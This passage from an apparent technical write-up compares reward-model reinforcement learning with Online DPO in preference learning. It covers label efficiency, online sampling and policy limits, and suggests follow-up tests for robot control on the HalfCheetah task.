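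The results match the theory, but the two methods had unequal access to preference information. The "strong reward model" was the oracle itself, so reinforcement learning received exact numerical scores and didn't have to learn a reward from preferences. On HalfCheetah, this would mean training on the true reward. Access to exact scores may also explain the effect of scale. When reward differences are larger, the oracle's choices become nearly certain, so they carry less information about how much better the winner was, while numerical scores still give the exact difference. The weak reward model learned from stored pairs, and the description mentions no later updates, whereas Online DPO trained on fresh samples.

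In a second experiment, the researchers trained a reward model and a DPO policy from the same starting model on the same stored labels. They used 1,000 to 9,000 pairs, labelled once for overall quality and once for safety. As the number of labels fell, the reward model did better than DPO's implicit reward on both. This is cleaner evidence for the advantage in label efficiency, though it compares the learned rewards, not the policies that would result from them.

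The paper finds the same pattern in other researchers' results. It cites a 2025 study by Razin and colleagues in which DPO learned rewards less well than a separate reward model on Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. In experiments from 2023 and 2024, reinforcement learning tended to outperform DPO when its reward model was accurate, but DPO beat PPO when the reward model was weak.

Evidence on online sampling alone is more mixed. Tang and colleagues found in 2024 that it helped on all four of their datasets. But in a 2025 experiment by Swamy and colleagues on a model with 1.4 billion parameters, online sampling improved DPO only a little. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* attributes this small gain to a policy too limited to represent the best behaviour. If so, online queries should help DPO most when the policy class is flexible.

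### What could carry over to control

The finding most likely to hold for robots is that a simple reward reduces the number of preference labels needed. This advantage depends on decisions having later consequences, and a HalfCheetah episode has 1,000 decisions, compared with two in the constructed task. Limits on what a policy can represent should also matter, since Gaussian policies are more restricted than a language model's choice among words. Letting the policy learn its standard deviation would remove some of that restriction.

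The evidence that Online DPO can compete with reinforcement learning comes from language models that already produce good answers some of the time, so it applies less well to robot policies that start from random parameters. Language-model experiments also usually give one reward for a whole response, which removes much of the benefit a reward model has on HalfCheetah, where it can score every step.

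These explanations make different predictions, so an experimenter with a clear result can test them:

| Result with online queries on both sides | Possible explanation | Further test |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-model RL leads with few labels, and the lead shrinks with more | The reward is simpler than the policy | Use a hidden reward that depends on many features of the gait |
| Reward-model RL leads at every label budget | The policy's log-ratios cannot fit the oracle's answers | Give both sides a more flexible action distribution |
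| Online DPO leads at every label budget | The reward model cannot represent what the oracle judges | Enlarge the reward network or give it more inputs |
| Reward-model RL leads from random parameters but not from a warm start | Online DPO never sampled the good behaviour | Add the same exploratory trajectories to both sides' queries |

If one method's lead remains after the relevant test, it probably has another cause. The first possible cause to check is the reinforcement learning algorithm, which most of these proofs assume is perfect.
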